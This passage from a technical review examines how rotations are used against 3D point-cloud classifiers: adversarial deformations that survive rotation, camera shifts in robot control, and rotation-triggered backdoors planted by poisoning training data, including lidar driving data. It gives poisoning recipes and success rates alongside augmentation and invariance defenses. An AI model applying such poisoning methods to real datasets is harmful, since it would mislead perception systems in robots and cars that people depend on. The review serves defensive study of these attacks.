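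Unlike TSI, which looks for rotations that cause an error, MaxOT looks for rotations that prevent one and then changes the shape until the classifier makes the error under those rotations too. The table gives the percentage of objects that the classifier assigned to the attacker's chosen class.

| Test | PointNet | PointNet++ | DGCNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bent shape, no rotation | 98.5 | 99.6 | 84.2 |
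| Bent with EOT, rotated | 76.2 | 74.3 | 65.7 |
| Bent with MaxOT, rotated | 82.5 | 84.1 | 72.4 |
| Bent with EOT, printed and scanned | 72.4 | – | – |
| Bent with MaxOT, printed and scanned | 80.1 | – | – |

The deformation causes these errors, and rotation mostly makes the attack less successful. Even with MaxOT, success is 12 to 16 points lower on rotated shapes than on unrotated ones. The shapes also had to change more, with the average distance between the original and altered clouds rising from 0.0031 to 0.0074 for PointNet. A tilt alone might cause some errors, but it would seldom produce the class the attacker wanted. Printing the unaltered objects and scanning them in the same poses would measure the effect of tilt alone, but the main experiments have no such control.

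The physical test used 50 prints for each method, so MaxOT's lead over EOT is about four objects and could be due to chance. Neither percentage corresponds to a whole number of objects out of 50, so the researchers presumably scored each print more than once.

Exact invariance would not stop this attack, and in one respect it would help the attacker. A bent shape that fools an exactly invariant classifier in one pose fools it in every pose, so the attacker would not need MaxOT.

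### Robots with a moved camera

A robot can run into the same problem without an attacker. Its control policy, the network that chooses its actions, may receive a point cloud whose coordinates are relative to the camera. If someone knocks the camera, the whole cloud rotates and shifts, but the right action stays the same because the robot and the objects haven't moved.

*Robust Point Cloud Reinforcement Learning via PCA-Based Canonicalization* trained policies in simulation by trial and error with the camera in one pose, then tested them with the camera in poses not used in training. The tasks included threading a needle through a hole, pushing spheres aside with the arm of the matching colour, and turning a tap.

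The standard policy's performance often dropped sharply when the camera moved. With PCA alignment, performance on the needle and sphere tasks fell only slightly. On the tap task, the two policies did about equally well under new views, probably because both also received numerical measurements of the scene that they could rely on. The paper reports these results as learning curves, so they can't be summarized as a single recovery rate.

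Moving the camera at random during training, the robotic equivalent of rotation augmentation, worked less well. Policies trained this way lost little performance under new views, but they never mastered the needle task and did worse on the spheres. In early trials, fully random rotations kept the policies from learning properly.

PCA alignment may not account for all of the improvement. The new method also thins the point cloud, first with a voxel grid and then by farthest-point sampling, and removing the second step lowered performance even with the camera in its training pose. The study includes no version with both thinning steps but without PCA. The proof of invariance doesn't cover the voxel grid, because that step comes before the alignment.

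The researchers also photographed two real tabletop scenes with a depth camera, removed the background, and compared each new view with the original. Alignment reduced the average distance between the clouds from 67.6 to 4.6 mm in one scene and from 24.2 to 3.4 mm in the other. Centring alone, without PCA, would achieve some of that reduction. For example, moving the camera back by 50 mm separated the clouds by 50.5 mm, and centring would remove most of that distance. The rotations are better evidence that PCA helps, since the clouds were 120.6 mm apart after a 10° turn and 5.9 mm apart once aligned, though part of the 120.6 mm may also come from a shift.

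No robot acted on the real scans, and a few millimetres could still matter in a task like threading a needle. The tests also covered only a handful of camera poses. A search for the worst pose would be more likely to find views where a PCA axis flips.

### Rotation as a trigger

In a backdoor attack, the attacker tampers with the training data so that the trained model gives a chosen answer whenever a certain pattern, the trigger, appears. *A Backdoor Attack against 3D Point Cloud Classifiers* (Xiang, Miller and colleagues, 2021) used a small cluster of extra points as the trigger. *PointBA* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2021) showed that a rotation can also serve as the trigger.

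Li and colleagues turned 5% of the training objects by 10° about the z-axis and relabelled them, for example as toilets. A network trained on this data learned to classify almost any object turned by 10° as a toilet. On ModelNet40, the rotation worked as a trigger on 93.1% to 97.5% of objects across four networks, while accuracy on ordinary test objects stayed between 85.9% and 89.8%. They reported that clean accuracy fell by no more than 2%. An angle of about 5° was enough for a high success rate.

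TSI, a test-time attack, leaves the training data alone but has to query the finished model. A backdoor attacker has to get poisoned files into the training set, perhaps by publishing a free dataset, but afterwards needs neither queries nor a search. Their success rates are not directly comparable, because TSI succeeds if the model predicts any wrong class, while a backdoor succeeds only if the model predicts the class the attacker chose.

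A 10° turn stands out only because ModelNet40's objects are aligned. Clean accuracy is therefore a poor measure of the harm, since the ordinary test objects never set off the trigger. In a less carefully aligned collection, some objects would sit at 10° by chance, and the poisoned classifier would label them as toilets even though no attacker had turned them.

Rotation can also make a different trigger more effective. In a second attack, Li and colleagues left every label correct and hid a small ball in some objects of the target class. They rotated these objects by up to 25° to make their shape harder to learn from, so that the network relied on the ball. On ModelNet10, a ten-class subset of ModelNet40, the attack succeeded 23.8% of the time without rotation, 40.2% with random rotations and 53.8% with rotations chosen by a search.

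### When augmentation removes the trigger

Random rotation during training should make triggered objects harder to distinguish from ordinary ones, but the results of two studies seem to conflict on how much rotation this takes. Gao, Bai and colleagues (2022) found in *Imperceptible and Robust Backdoor Attack in 3D Point Cloud* that augmentation with rotations of up to 10° barely weakened a 10° trigger, which still succeeded 97.5% of the time. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Stealthy Patch-Wise Backdoor Attack in 3D Point Cloud via Curvature Awareness* that augmentation with rotations of up to 10° cut the attack success rate from 96.7% to 7.7%.

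The direction of the random turns could explain the conflict. Gao and colleagues turned objects in only one direction. Feng and colleagues give only a maximum angle, and the last row of the table is based on the assumption that they turned objects in both directions. The two middle columns follow from adding the 10° trigger to each range.

| Random turn in training | Ordinary objects end up at | Triggered objects end up at | Attack success (%) |
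|---|---|---|---|
| 0° to 10° | 0° to 10° | 10° to 20° | 97.5 |
| 0° to 20° | 0° to 20° | 10° to 30° | 11.7 |
| 0° to 360° | any angle | any angle | 3.4 |
| −10° to 10° | −10° to 10° | 0° to 20° | 7.7 |

In the first row the two groups do not overlap, so the network can still tell them apart. In the second and fourth rows they overlap by half, and the attack mostly fails.

The augmentation also has to rotate objects about the right axis. Li and colleagues found that it stopped their trigger only when the rotations were about the z-axis. When Feng and colleagues rotated objects by up to 10° about all three axes, the trigger still worked 30.5% of the time.

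Uniformly random rotations from all of SO(3) cover every possible trigger, so the poisoned objects become ordinary objects with wrong labels. Gao and colleagues still measured an attack success rate of 13.7% on ModelNet10 with outlier removal and rotations of up to 360° about all three axes. Ordinary mistakes may account for part of that figure, because the target class was "table", which a network can easily confuse with "desk".

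### What exact invariance would do

An exactly invariant classifier f can't learn a rotation trigger at all. If R is the trigger rotation, t the attacker's class and y the true class of an object X, then f(RX) = f(X), so

$$\Pr[f(RX)=t\mid y\neq t]=\Pr[f(X)=t\mid y\neq t].$$

The attack succeeds only as often as the model would mistake an untouched object for t. The wrong labels can still make the model less accurate, as any mislabelled data can. This argument is a proof, and the point-cloud experiments with rotation triggers by Li, Gao, Feng and their colleagues did not test it because they all used unconstrained networks.

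Fan, He and colleagues ran the nearest experiment, on meshes, in *Be Careful with Rotation* (2022). They tried ten random rotations as triggers on MeshCNN, which describes each edge of a mesh by angles and length ratios that rotation can't change. The attack's success rate averaged 8.3% and ranged from 4.6% to 12.9%. They calculated this over all test objects, including those that already belonged to the target class. If the 22 classes in the test were equally common, a perfect network that ignored the trigger would still produce a 4.5% success rate, almost exactly the lowest result.

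Fan and colleagues conclude that pure rotation can't plant a backdoor in mesh networks, although they tested only one, MeshCNN. Their own trigger, a "noisy rotation", adds small numbers to the entries of the identity matrix. It worked 100% of the time, and the backdoored network classified 92.6% of clean meshes correctly.

A noisy rotation distorts an object's shape, so unlike a true rotation, it isn't an isometry. For instance, adding 0.1 to one off-diagonal entry of the identity matrix sends (x, y, z) to (x + 0.1y, y, z), which stretches the object by about 5% in some directions and compresses it by about 5% in others. An invariant network can detect this change. Augmentation with random rotation and scaling lowered the trigger's success by only about 5%.

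Gao and colleagues also moved on to a trigger that warps the object locally. *Information Blackhole* (2026) describes the same shift across the field, from rotations and added points, which preprocessing can weaken, to triggers built into an object's geometry. Exact invariance doesn't rule out these geometric triggers.

### Lidar and the road

Rotation failures could do the most harm in lidar, the laser scanning that many self-driving cars use, but the road limits which rotations occur. A car can face any direction, and ordinary driving data include many headings. Tilts are smaller, and even a steep 10% slope tilts a vehicle by 5.7°, about the range in which TSI fooled PointNet on 18% of objects. Large tilts mostly follow accidents, such as when a lorry overturns or a cyclist falls, and correct classification matters a great deal in those cases.

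Rotation triggers work on real lidar data, though less reliably. In *Stealthy and Robust Backdoor Attack against 3D Point Clouds*, Ning, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested one on objects from KITTI, a collection of driving scans. It succeeded on 62.8% to 91.9% of objects across six networks, with clean accuracy between 85.4% and 87.2%. For PointNet, outlier removal alone barely changed the success rate, but adding random rotations of up to 20° about one axis cut it to 1.0%. Adding rotations of up to 360° about all axes did not help further and lowered clean accuracy from 85.5% to 80.0%.

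These networks classified single objects, whereas a detector has to find objects in a whole scene, so rotating one car is not an isometry of the detector's input. Tilting the sensor is closer to an isometry, but it also changes which surfaces the laser reaches.

Researchers have also tried backdoor attacks on full detectors, using other triggers. *MOBA* (2025) describes an earlier attack in which a large ball on a car's roof stops a poisoned detector from locating the car properly, and develops a trigger based on how strongly a surface material reflects the laser. *Mirage* (2026) attacks detectors without changing any training labels. Neither paper shows how rotating a scene affects a detector.

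The accidents in this literature are hypothetical. Gao and colleagues imagine a carmaker that trains on poisoned data from a supplier, but they confined their own experiments to the laboratory. The traffic cone misclassified in Zhao and colleagues' work was a digital model.
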